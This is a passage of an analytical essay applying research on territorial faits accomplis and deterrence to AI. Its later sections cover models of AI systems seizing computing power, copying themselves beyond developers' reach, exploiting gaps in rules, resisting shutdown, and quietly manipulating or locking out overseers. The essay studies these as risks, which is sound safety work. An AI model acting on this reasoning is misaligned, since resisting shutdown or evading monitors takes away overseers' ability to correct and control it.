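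Altman argues that the relation between conquest and war changed more. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Now they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. They also increasingly choose places where the victim is less likely to fight, such as those with few inhabitants and no garrison. Since seizures of such places have not declined, Altman concludes that states are restrained mainly from aggression that is likely to cause war, not from taking territory as such. On his account, conquest changed because war became rarer, not the other way round.

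This change in what challengers choose to seize is the closest Altman's research comes to evidence of successful deterrence, since a seizure that never happened leaves no record. If challengers increasingly pick empty and undefended places, they probably expect a serious response elsewhere. A garrison may deter them by making the land harder to take or by serving as a tripwire, and Altman's finding is consistent with both.

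Russia's actions in Ukraine show how much the size of a seizure can affect whether the victim fights. The National Interest wrote in 2018 that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to seize Kyiv as well as Crimea. In 2022, Russian troops advanced on Kyiv and Ukraine fought.

Even nuclear weapons have not prevented clashes over small pieces of land. According to Altman's 2018 slides, nuclear powers had fought each other twice. China and the Soviet Union clashed over an island in a border river in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over mountain positions at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. Each side could have threatened enormous destruction, but it was hard to believe that anyone would carry out such a threat over an island or a ridge. Neither conflict became a nuclear war, so the weapons may have limited the fighting.

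If AIs chose targets the way states do, their developers would first lose small, neglected things, such as spare capacity on an unmonitored server.

A challenger that keeps the territory it seized may still not get what it wanted. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) observes that wars are increasingly faits accomplis and that other states often don't recognise the outcome as legal. He thinks the territorial integrity norm can't adequately explain this change, but he does describe conquest as having declined. Altman instead stresses how much conquest persists. They may disagree partly because they count different things as conquest, since a state can occupy land for decades without gaining legal title to it.

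States can slowly punish a seizure of territory by refusing to recognize it, and they can keep doing so long after reversing it by force would bring unacceptable losses. How much this deters a challenger depends on how much it wants recognition. A government may want foreign companies to invest in its new province, or other states to accept its new borders. An AI that took over some processors could use them without anyone's approval, so refusing recognition would probably do little to deter it.

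### Why states take land of so little value

A 36% risk of war seems high for territory that is often small and empty. By the earlier calculation of expected gains, if war would lose the challenger the territory, that risk should deter it whenever its other losses from the war would exceed about 1.8 times the territory's value. For a barren hilltop, the losses from almost any war would exceed that threshold. Challengers who went ahead must therefore have thought their own risk was much lower than average, or expected to gain something besides the land.

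In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that actors more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and that neither the territory's material value nor its ethnic make-up explains most attempts at conquest since 1945. They trace many of these attempts to careerist incentives within militaries. An officer who plants a flag on a disputed ridge may win a promotion, whatever the ridge is worth, while the whole country bears the risk of war.

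*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, combines statistical tests with case studies that include the Falklands dispute and the 1963 Sand War between Morocco and Algeria. It links growing domestic turbulence to land grabs. It also finds that when the two sides have unequal information, leaders at high risk of overthrow carry out ill-judged land grabs that are more likely to escalate. These leaders may have less to fear from a foreign war than from opponents at home.

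Altman's book *Taking Territory* brings much of this research together and extends it to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. The book argues that miscalculated faits accomplis caused many of the wars since 1945, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center. It attributes many seizures to domestic politics, the ambitions of military officers and concern about image. The 175 attempts appear to include large-scale conquests as well as small seizures, so the increase from 112 doesn't mean states carried out 63 new land grabs after 2016.

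If these accounts are right, deterrence by punishment has a weakness unrelated to timing. A threat to harm a country may not influence an officer who expects a medal, even if he is certain that his country will suffer. The threat has to reach whoever makes the decision, and governments don't always make it themselves. In 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria began seizing the region without permission from Tokyo. Their own superiors first had to decide whether to accept the result, and the government later accepted what they had done.

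An AI agent that exceeds its instructions would put its operators in a similar position. The agent presumably wouldn't want a promotion, but its reasons for taking something might have just as little to do with how much people value it. Its operators could then misjudge both what it was likely to take and what threat would stop it.

### How often deterrence fails

Altman's totals do not show whether threats to defend territory usually fail, although they may give that impression. They leave out the cases in which a state wanted to seize territory and decided against it. Suppose that states carried out 84 seizures between 1918 and 2016. Deterrence would have failed in 70% of cases if they had seriously considered 120 seizures, but in only 1% if they had considered 8,400, and Altman's data would be the same either way.

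Nobody has a reliable list of seizures that leaders considered and rejected. Researchers could use the number of territorial disputes as a substitute, but in many disputes neither side ever thinks of sending troops. In others, a government may give up the idea of a seizure because it lacks ships or money rather than because of the defender's threats.

Selection bias also affects the outcomes. Challengers usually avoid seizures that they expect to provoke a war, so the 77 initial seizures in the manuscript are more likely than a random sample of possible seizures to be cases where the challenger thought the victim would give in. Although 64% of them didn't lead to war, a state wouldn't necessarily tolerate the loss of a typical piece of its territory that often. War would probably have been much more likely over the places that challengers left alone.

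Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats help a state to compel others. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that this debate is misleading because it doesn't take enough account of strategic selection. States decide whether to issue a threat partly by guessing how it will turn out, so the threats they make are a poor guide to how other threats would have turned out. Comparing land grabs with coerced cessions has the same weakness, since a state that can easily seize an empty island has little reason to try a threat first.

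The totals also can't separate the effect of speed from that of other advantages. A challenger may succeed because it moves quickly, because the territory is empty, or because the victim doesn't think the territory is worth a war. To isolate the effect of speed, a researcher would have to compare fast and slow seizures of similar territory from similar victims.

There is some reason to doubt that speed was usually decisive. These victims still had a government and usually an army after the seizure, and most could take weeks or months to plan a response. Challengers nevertheless kept the land in about half of all the manuscript's cases, counting retaliation. Lack of time can't explain most of those outcomes. The victims more likely thought that a response would fail or would be worse than losing the land. If people facing an AI thought the same, deciding faster would not make them more willing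 to respond after a loss.

Every challenger in Altman's data is a state, and none acted at machine speed, so the figures can't give the probability that an AI would ignore a human threat. Unlike historians, AI researchers can place the same system in the same simulated situation hundreds of times, with and without the threat of a penalty, and count how often it takes what it shouldn't and how often it holds back. They would then know how many chances it had, although a system that recognised the test might behave differently outside it.

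## Cases and survey experiments on deterring or reversing a seizure

Archives, memoirs and meeting minutes sometimes show what a challenger expected before it seized territory, and why the defender responded as it did. Two cases bear directly on late responses, because the defender was too slow to stop the seizure. Britain retook the Falkland Islands ten weeks after Argentina seized them in 1982, while Russia still held Crimea a decade after taking it from Ukraine in 2014.

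### The Falklands and Crimea

| Stage | Falklands, 1982 | Crimea, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 2 April: Argentine troops land, and the small British garrison surrenders the same morning | 27 February: armed men without insignia occupy Crimea's parliament, and over the next days they surround Ukrainian bases |
| Detection and attribution | 31 March: British intelligence warns of an invasion. 2 April: Argentina announces it | 28 February: Ukraine's interior minister accuses Russia of an armed invasion. 17 April: Vladimir Putin admits that Russian troops took part |
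| Decision | 2 April: the British cabinet agrees to send a naval task force | 28 February: Ukraine's security council decides against martial law |
| Response | 5 April: the first large warships sail. 1 May: air attacks begin. 21 May: British troops land | 17 March: the United States and the European Union impose sanctions on officials. 24 March: Kyiv orders its remaining troops to leave |
| Outcome | 14 June: the Argentine garrison surrenders | 18 March: Russia signs a treaty annexing Crimea |

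Britain knew who had taken the Falklands and decided within a day how to respond. Nearly all the delay came from sending a fleet 8,000 miles and preparing it to fight. The fleet could still have sailed if the Argentine landing had taken ten minutes instead of a morning. Argentina had captured fewer than a hundred British marines, and the ships, aircraft and army Britain needed to respond were far out of Argentina's reach. Britain was also willing to use these forces despite the risk of heavy losses. The war killed 255 British service personnel and 649 Argentines, over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants.

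Ukraine also knew quickly what was happening, despite Russia's denials, but it had little to respond with. According to minutes that Ukraine published in 2016, the acting defence minister told the security council that he could assemble about 5,000 combat-ready troops from the whole country. Russia already had thousands of troops in Crimea, at naval bases it rented from Ukraine, and tens of thousands more near the border. Ukraine lost most of its navy in the seizure, but its army had been weak beforehand.

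Deciding faster might have helped Kyiv in the first day or two, when Ukrainian units on the peninsula could perhaps have driven out the men in the parliament building. After that, Ukraine would have been fighting a much stronger neighbour whether it acted in the first week or the tenth. The defender that took longer to act got its territory back, but the two cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

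Britain won the war only after it had failed to deter the invasion. 大西 (Onishi, 2023), in *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, points out that Argentina had prepared no defence of the islands against a British return. The ruling junta thought that Britain had more important concerns than some distant islands, and saw that Britain was cutting its navy. It also expected the United States to stay neutral, which would make a British attack less likely. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, calls the war a classic example of leaders who simply believed that the other side would not fight.

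Britain's recapture of the Falklands shows that a completed seizure can be reversed, but it is a poor example of deterrence by the threat of a late response, because Argentina's junta never expected one.

### Threats to reverse a completed seizure

Britain first demanded that Argentina withdraw, while the British fleet was on its way. Onishi looked for other cases in which a state threatened force to undo a completed seizure, starting from a dataset of 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to compel other states to do something. Ten of the 104 threats made after the Second World War were such cases.

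| Seizure | Taker | State making the threat | What became of the gain | Why the taker refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buraimi oasis, 1952 | Saudi Arabia | Britain | Britain retook it in 1955 | Doubted the other side's will |
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Egypt | Britain and France | Egypt kept it | Doubted their will; expected to hold out; couldn't back down |
| Missile bases in Cuba, 1962 | Soviet Union | United States | The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles | Agreed to withdraw |
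| Rann of Kutch, 1965 | Pakistan | India | Pakistan withdrew, but arbitrators then awarded it the area | Expected to hold out |
| Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Israel reopened them by force | Doubted Israel's will; expected to hold out |
| Sinai, taken in 1967 | Israel | Egypt, from 1969 | Israel kept it when the fighting ended in 1970 | Expected to hold out |
| Missiles in the Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Syria | Israel | Israel destroyed them in 1982 | Doubted Israel's will |
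| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina | Britain | Britain retook them | Doubted Britain's will; expected to hold out; couldn't back down |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq | United States | A US-led coalition drove Iraq out in 1991 | Expected to hold out |
| Badme, 1998 | Eritrea | Ethiopia | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 | Expected to hold out |

The list uses a wide definition. It includes Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, which Altman classes as brute force, and two missile deployments that took no territory.

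Only the American threat over Cuba succeeded, a success rate of 10%, compared with 33.3% for all the post-war threats in the dataset. The gap could be luck. If each threat had a one-in-three chance of working, ten threats would produce one success or none about 10% of the time.

All nine failures led to fighting, and in six of them the victim later reversed the seizure by force, sometimes after a long delay. Israel destroyed the Syrian missiles a year after they arrived, and Britain took three years to retake Buraimi. Force often worked where threats had failed. But these victims were probably more determined than most, because states that quietly accepted their losses never made a threat and so aren't on the list.

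In five of the failures, the taker doubted that the other side would fight. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, thought Britain was most likely to attack immediately after he nationalised the Suez Canal, but he knew Britain had too few forces in the Mediterranean to attack then. He expected world opinion to make an attack harder as time passed, and he took the British and French ultimatum for a bluff. Several takers also relied on the United States to restrain its allies.

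In seven cases, the taker expected to win a fight or at least hold out. Pakistan and Israel had good reason to expect this, at least in the fighting that took place. Others were badly wrong. In 1967 Egypt's commanders believed that more than 80% of their air force would survive an Israeli first strike, but the strike destroyed it. Saddam Hussein thought he could make the Americans leave if Iraq lost no more than four soldiers for each American soldier lost.

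The remaining explanation is that a successful seizure can create domestic pressure that makes it hard for the taker to back down. The Argentine junta had planned to expel the British garrison, withdraw its own troops and negotiate over the islands' future. It changed its mind when crowds cheered the invasion, and promised that Argentina would never leave. Nasser would probably have lost power if he had handed back the canal. Onishi finds this pressure only in cases where the taker also doubted the other side's will and expected to hold out, so it is unclear whether the pressure alone would have stopped the taker from backing down.

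Onishi finds that many of these beliefs predated the seizure and rarely changed until fighting proved them wrong. States that expected a strong response had probably not attempted a seizure, as in Altman's data. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the same threats work on states that haven't yet seized anything. It does suggest that a warning alone would be unlikely to sway an AI that took computing power because it predicted its operators would tolerate the loss. The operators would have to give it a new reason to believe them or take the computing power back.

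Even the success in Cuba was only partly a reversal. American aircraft photographed the missile sites while Soviet crews were still building them, so the United States was also interrupting an unfinished deployment. And it made concessions in return for the withdrawal. It ended the naval blockade, promised not to invade Cuba and removed its own missiles from Turkey.

### Gaps in a red line

To deter a seizure, a state often draws a red line by announcing which act will bring a response. Altman (2015) argues in the doctoral thesis *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that challengers look for gray areas in these lines and take as much as they can without clearly crossing them or opening fire. Altman sees a crisis more as a search for ways to gain ground without attacking than as a contest to prove who is willing to fight, and tests the idea on the Berlin Blockade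 of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

In Berlin, the gap in the Western powers' threat was that it did not clearly cover a blockade. Everyone understood that an attack on Western troops could mean war, but in June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals that supplied the western half of the city without attacking anyone. The Western powers had a written agreement on air routes to Berlin but none on access by land. An armed convoy might have had to shoot its way through, so they sent supplies by air. Like the blockade, the airlift was meant to leave the other side to start the shooting, because Moscow would have had to shoot down unarmed aircraft to enforce the blockade completely. Moscow gave up in May 1949.

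The American line over Cuba had different faults. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against putting offensive missiles on the island, but the Soviet Union was already shipping them. The shipments were secret, which made the line hard to enforce. Because the warning was about offensive weapons, Soviet officials could also claim that whatever they were sending was for defence.

Altman finds that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Seizures in such places were less likely to provoke a war. We would need to know what share of all disputed territory is gray in this sense to tell whether challengers prefer it.

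Rules for AI systems can have similar gaps. A company might forbid an AI agent from copying itself to outside machines without saying whether servers the company rents from a cloud provider count as outside. The company might also have no record of what the agent runs on those servers. An agent trying to expand could use either gap, and its operators would then have to decide whether it had broken a rule.

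### Do tripwires deter?

One way to make a line harder to cross without an attack is to station soldiers on it. In his 2018 slides, Altman says such tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis and cites West Berlin as the precedent. He considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, a serious vulnerability. He acknowledges that sending troops there would be risky and might itself be a fait accompli. An ally's troops may also deter too little, and American troops may not be worth the danger to the United States.

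In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Reiter and Poast disagree, doubting that the deaths of a tripwire's soldiers would commit their government to war. American deaths in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led to withdrawals. In the autumn of 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 sailors, but there was no public outcry, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%.

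They also argue that a challenger may attack even if it expects the deaths of tripwire troops to bring a larger response. If it can overrun the tripwire and dig in before reinforcements arrive, it makes the response more difficult and may deter the defender from responding at all. Speed therefore affects deterrence by punishment as well as deterrence by denial, and its effect depends on how much the challenger can strengthen its position between the seizure and the response.

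Germany's plans in 1914 show an attacker that expected a response but discounted it because of the delay. Its generals assumed that Britain would enter the war if they invaded Belgium, and they went ahead because they thought British troops would arrive too late to save Belgium or France. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that defending the fortress city of Liège would take 60,000 troops, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. Reiter and Poast think a substantial British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany and perhaps prevented the First World War, though nobody can test that.

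Korea allows a more direct comparison. When Kim Il Sung asked for Soviet support for an invasion of the South in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September only a few hundred to a few thousand remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, telling Kim that the war must be quick so that the Americans would "not have time to come to their senses".

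Between the two decisions, most of the American troops left, but the Soviet Union also tested an atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China. Another view is that Stalin stopped believing the United States would fight, especially after a speech by the American secretary of state that seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin kept worrying about American intervention. The United States did intervene, and South Korea survived.

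Reiter and Poast also disagree with Altman about West Berlin. They say the archives contain no sign that Soviet or East German leaders discussed invading the city, even as a contingency, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. This weakens Altman's precedent but does not quite refute it, because successful deterrence could also explain the lack of discussion. If Soviet leaders took it for granted that an invasion would mean war with the United States, they had no reason to discuss one.

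### What the public would demand

Tripwires are supposed to work partly through public opinion. Once soldiers have died, voters are expected to demand retaliation and punish a leader who refuses. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends a version of this theory, arguing that in every country nationalism makes even a small force enough to commit the defender to retaliate.

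*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), an article by Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward for the political science site Good Authority, describes an experiment on the American public's support for intervening when one country attacks another. They recruited 1,200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and had each person compare five pairs of imaginary crises. They varied 15 features of the crises at random to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

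| Feature of the crisis | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No troops | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No troops | about +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 |
| Roughly even chance of success | Almost certain success | about −6 |
| Intervention would probably fail | Almost certain success | about −15 |
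| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

The presence of troops affected support much less than the prospects of success and the number of casualties did. Tens of thousands of troops added no more support than a few thousand. But the attacker had not yet hit any American soldiers in these scenarios, so the experiment left out the deaths that are supposed to set off the tripwire.

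Musgrave and Ward's working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reports two experiments in which attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly. The answers fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. The published article, *The tripwire effect* (Musgrave and Ward, 2023), combined a random-features design with short stories about a crisis, and concluded that the tripwire effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

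Other surveys have found that deaths increase disapproval of inaction when a leader has already made a threat. Reiter and Poast describe an experiment by Michael Tomz in which an American president threatens to push out an invader and then does nothing. Participants disapproved more strongly if they had read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar reaction in Britain to the deaths of four combat pilots.

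In July 2024, the polling organisation NORC ran a larger survey, according to an article on the news site of Vandenbroeck that was apparently republished from elsewhere. NORC asked 2,000 members of the American public and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on a US aircraft carrier. Support for a counterstrike was 51% among the half who read that nobody had died and 57% among the half who read that 250 sailors had died. Each half included about 1,000 members of the public, so sampling error alone means the true difference among them could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

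The NORC survey and the working paper differ on motives. Only 36% of the public in the survey said revenge was a very important reason for their answer, and those who wanted a counterstrike after the deaths more often cited the country's reputation. People may prefer to give a more respectable reason, so the experimental result is perhaps the better guide to their motives.

A six-point effect is small for a theory in which soldiers' deaths make retaliation almost unavoidable. But half of the respondents wanted to strike back even when nobody had died, so a challenger might conclude that the deaths would change little and still decide that an attack was too dangerous. The surveys also measure what people say about an imaginary crisis, not what a foreign leader expects a real government to do.

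### Which seizures to plan for

Much of the tripwire dispute may come from using "fait accompli" for very different acts. The cases that Reiter and Poast study in detail are invasions of whole countries, which would count as brute force in Altman's terms. Kofman makes the same complaint about American defence planners, who describe a Russian conquest of the Baltic states or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as a fait accompli, although neither would be a limited gain.

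Kofman thinks the mistake leads them to the wrong remedy. They study which weapons Russia and China have, infer what the two countries intend to do with them, and propose buying enough weapons to restore the military balance. In his view, states choose what to seize mainly by judging how much it matters to each side and whether the defender will fight. More forces can help convince an attacker that the defender will fight, but the benefit falls off quickly after the first investment. He praises Sweden for stationing a small force on the island of Gotland, where an invader would now have to confront soldiers. He also thinks large conquests would be much easier and cheaper to deter than real faits accomplis.

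Small garrisons and large ones may therefore suit different threats. A few soldiers can deter a challenger that hopes to take an empty island without a fight, because their presence makes a fight certain. They will hardly matter against a challenger prepared to fight a war for a whole country, where the defender needs enough soldiers to slow the attack. Reiter and Poast would not entirely agree, since they recommend substantial forces even for the Norwegian Arctic islands of Svalbard, but their historical evidence doesn't cover places like that.

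Kofman adds that faits accomplis between modern great powers are usually about position, not land. In 1999, Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina in Kosovo before NATO's peacekeepers could get there. This gave Russia a bargaining advantage that NATO could have removed only by confronting the troops. An AI that gave itself access to a payment system or a monitoring tool would be making a gain of this kind, because the access would matter for what it allowed the AI to do or prevent next.

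### Responding late to an AI

The survey results depend on having soldiers and voters. A data centre has no garrison whose deaths could anger the public, and its operators can usually shut down a machine without asking voters. An AI would also be unlikely to face cheering crowds that made it impossible to give back what it had taken. An alarm that detects an intruder could serve as a different kind of tripwire by triggering a response automatically, but that response would not depend on how anyone felt about the loss.

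Other findings don't depend on armies or borders. Anyone who seizes something can misjudge whether the victim will respond, as Argentina did, and the victim can have too little left to respond with, as Ukraine did. Operators deciding whether to shut down an AI would probably also consider the chance of success and the damage a shutdown would do, though nobody has shown that they would weigh these factors as the survey participants did.

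Whether a seizure can be reversed depends on what the taker can do before the other side responds. Argentina had seven weeks to prepare before the British landed in the Falklands, but it was still defending roughly the same islands with roughly the same kind of army. In seven weeks, an AI could copy itself to many more machines or use its access to gain more. Unlike Argentina's capture of the islands, some of the AI's gains might also be irreversible, because operators who retake a server cannot restore the secrecy of data the AI has already sent elsewhere.

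## Arguments from bargaining theory about AI and humans

People and AI systems have never fought a war, so researchers have used theories of why states fight to study how likely one is. They mostly consider an AI that tries to take control outright, which would be brute force. Their arguments are still relevant to smaller seizures, because an AI deciding whether to take some computing power would also have to weigh its possible gain against what people might do in response and what they might do to it even if it took nothing.

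### Why a deal might fail

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people. The restriction on power matters most, because a much weaker AI would pose little danger, while a much stronger one would lose almost nothing by fighting and so have no reason to bargain. In the wide range between these extremes, war would damage both sides, but Goldstein sees three reasons why they might fight anyway.

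One reason bargaining between AI and humans could fail is that they may disagree about who would win a war. Developers find AI capabilities hard to measure and can't reliably interpret how a system reaches its decisions. A war against AI would also involve new kinds of weapons, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same information. For deterrence, the AI's mistakes matter as much as people's. An AI may have learned a great deal about human behaviour and still misjudge what a few tired operators will do on a particular night, much as Argentina's junta misjudged the British cabinet.

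Another obstacle to a deal is that the balance of power keeps changing. AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and an AI might learn to improve itself. Neither side can then trust a deal to last, and people, like the declining state in Hastey's model, may prefer to fight while they are still strong. The best choice for a growing AI is less obvious. An AI that expects to be much stronger in a year has a good reason to wait, unless its developers are likely to retrain or replace it first. Goldstein doesn't discuss this choice when setting out the problem, but this reasoning suggests that frequent replacement could push an AI to act early.

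The remaining reason is a lack of focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion. Armies can agree to spare cities, stop at a border or treat prisoners decently because each side has cities, borders and soldiers, but an AI may have none of these. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory so that the two sides have more in common.

Limited seizures could have the same problem. A state that stops at a river gives its victim some reason to believe it will go no further, but there is no such natural boundary around a tenth of a data centre's processors. Operators who can't tell where an AI intends to stop might treat a small theft as the start of a takeover. That would help deter theft by making it riskier for the AI, but it would also make a dispute harder to settle once it had begun.

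Goldstein's proposals follow from the diagnosis, and none of them involves humans responding faster. He wants people to monitor AI capabilities more closely, cap how fast those capabilities increase and perhaps let AI systems take part in democratic politics.

### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reduce the conflict to a game with two players, humanity and one misaligned AI of moderate power. Each can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means switching off the AI or retraining it so that it no longer pursues its own goals. For the AI, it means leaving people permanently unable to interfere. The payoffs are illustrative:

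| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000; AI 1,000 | People 5,000; AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0; AI 5,000 | People 3,000; AI 3,000 |

*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that today's law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. If people ignore the AI, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

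In this game, the two sides each move once, at the same time, and if only one attacks, the other is left with nothing. Neither can retaliate, so threats cannot work. The rules therefore amount to assuming that a human response would come too late.

Suppose instead that people can still retaliate after an attack. If the AI attacks while people are ignoring it, they retaliate with probability q, which cuts its payoff from 5,000 to 1,000. Attacking is then worth 5,000 − 4,000q on average. When q is above one half, this is less than the 3,000 the AI gets from peace, so the threat would deter an AI that expected people to leave it alone. But people would still get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and an AI that knew this would expect an attack and strike first. More reliable threats therefore do not bring peace here unless people also have a reason to hold back.

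Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the basic private-law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. Trade could then make peace more valuable. If trade raised the peaceful payoff from 3,000 to 6,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack, so they would also need some reason to trust each other.

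### The risk of being shut down

People's power to shut down an AI is supposed to keep it in check, but it can also give the AI a reason to rebel. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when that reason is strong enough. An AI earns one unit of reward at each step for as long as it runs. At each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. The AI values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, where γ is less than 1, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1. If it never rebels, its expected reward is:

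1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

It can instead confront people. This uses up one step and brings a single loss of C, but removes the danger of shutdown for ever. Confrontation is worth:

γ/(1 − γ) − C

The AI does better by confronting people if C is less than γ/(1 − γ) minus the reward from cooperating. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, that difference is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75. A patient AI would therefore give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a small risk at each step. An AI with γ at 0.5 would not confront people even if C were zero and the chance of shutdown were 50% per step, because it cares too little about the future.

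The result is very sensitive to p, the chance of shutdown per step. In the same formula, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% lowers the largest loss the AI would accept from about 49 to about 8. If p is zero, the AI never rebels because it has nothing to escape.

Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted and misaligned AI will confront people by default, but the model assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it can fail, the AI's choice depends on its chance of success. Suppose that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and that C is 1. The AI then gets 98 if confrontation succeeds, −1 if it fails and 50.25 if it cooperates instead, so confrontation is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 52%.

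Saklakov also lets people respond to the AI's incentives. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and each side fully knows the other's incentives. Saklakov finds that a stable peace is possible only if rebellion would leave the AI worse off, because otherwise people would have no reason to trust it. But Saklakov argues elsewhere in the paper that working out an AI's incentives could be computationally infeasible. In practice, people would be guessing, and some would shut down AIs that had no intention of rebelling.

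### A higher threshold for deterrence

The earlier threshold for punishment set the value of doing nothing at 0. If an AI expects people to shut it down or retrain it however it behaves, doing nothing has an expected loss, s. Suppose that the AI could escape this danger by an act that brings a gain g if it goes unpunished and a loss c if people punish it. The threat deters the AI when:

(1 − q)g − qc < −s

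The chance of punishment, q, must therefore be greater than (g + s)/(g + c). With g = 10, c = 40 and s = 10, the threshold is 20/50, or 0.4, twice what it was when doing nothing was safe. The 0.324 chance of punishment in the earlier example no longer deters the AI, because acting loses it 6.2 on average, while doing nothing loses it 10.

The threshold depends on whether the act ends the danger to the AI. An AI that copies itself out of its developers' reach may no longer have to fear them, but one that only steals some computing time is still running on their machines and can expect the same treatment later. In that case s applies after an unpunished theft too, and the threshold is g/(g + c − s), assuming that an AI shut down as punishment has nothing more to lose.

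| The AI's situation | Threshold | With g = 10, c = 40 | Does a 0.324 chance deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing is safe | g/(g + c) | 0.2 | Yes |
| Doing nothing loses 10, and the act doesn't end the danger | g/(g + c − s) | 0.25 | Yes |
| Doing nothing loses 10, and the act ends the danger | (g + s)/(g + c) | 0.4 | No |

Fear of shutdown therefore gives an AI only slightly more reason to steal but much more reason to escape. These calculations are illustrative, like the ones they extend, and none of the papers derives these results.

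People can restore deterrence without responding faster, by reducing the chance that they will shut down an AI that has done nothing wrong. If shutdown means a loss of 40, an s of 10 corresponds to a 25% chance of such a shutdown. Once that chance falls below 15.5%, a 0.324 chance of punishment deters escape again. If s is as large as c, even certain punishment cannot deter escape, because the AI has nothing left to lose.

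This explains why it is hard to escape the trap that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which each side has an incentive to strike first. The more people fear an AI, the more likely they are to shut it down as a precaution, and the less the AI loses by acting first. Rendall and colleagues also think people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent, and that deadline makes the trap worse. They expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which they think makes preventive war between states less likely. Such complacency would also make a precautionary shutdown less likely, but it would probably make people slower to notice a real seizure.

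### Escaping oversight slowly

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that as long as human overseers might step in, an AI with a fixed goal can expect to achieve less of it, whatever the goal is. Clark calls this reduction the discount, d, which plays the same role as s. In Saklakov's example, an AI that could never be shut down would expect a reward of 100 and a cooperative one 50.25, so d would be 49.75.

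The AI can accept the discount, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. Clark compares each alternative with simply complying. If an attempt succeeds with probability q<sub>i</sub> and recovers Δ<sub>i</sub> of the discount, costs c<sub>i</sub> to mount, and provokes an intervention with probability p<sub>i</sub> that would lose the AI d′<sub>i</sub>, its value is:

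q<sub>i</sub>Δ<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>(d′<sub>i</sub> − d)

For example, suppose the discount is 10 and a provoked intervention would lose the AI 40, which is 30 more than the discount. An attempt lowers the AI's payoff by 1, has a 50% chance of recovering 8 and has a 30% chance of provoking people. It is therefore worth 4 − 1 − 9 = −6, so the AI is better off complying. If the attempt were much harder to notice and the chance of provoking people fell to 5%, it would be worth 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5.

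It is useful to distinguish failing from getting caught, because many of an AI's attempts to influence people would fail without anyone noticing. Such attempts are also slow. An AI that became so useful that nobody wanted to turn it off would have weakened human control over months or years, with no single act for people to interrupt. If an AI can weaken human control this way, machine speed is not people's most important worry.

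Clark's main argument is that an AI that values human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still manipulate or lock out the few people who could override it, because they are such a small part of the population whose welfare it values. The paper does not measure how much any real system discounts the welfare of those few people. The argument also does not cover an AI that thinks human intervention might correct its mistakes, since oversight can benefit such an AI.

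### What an AI would lose by taking everything

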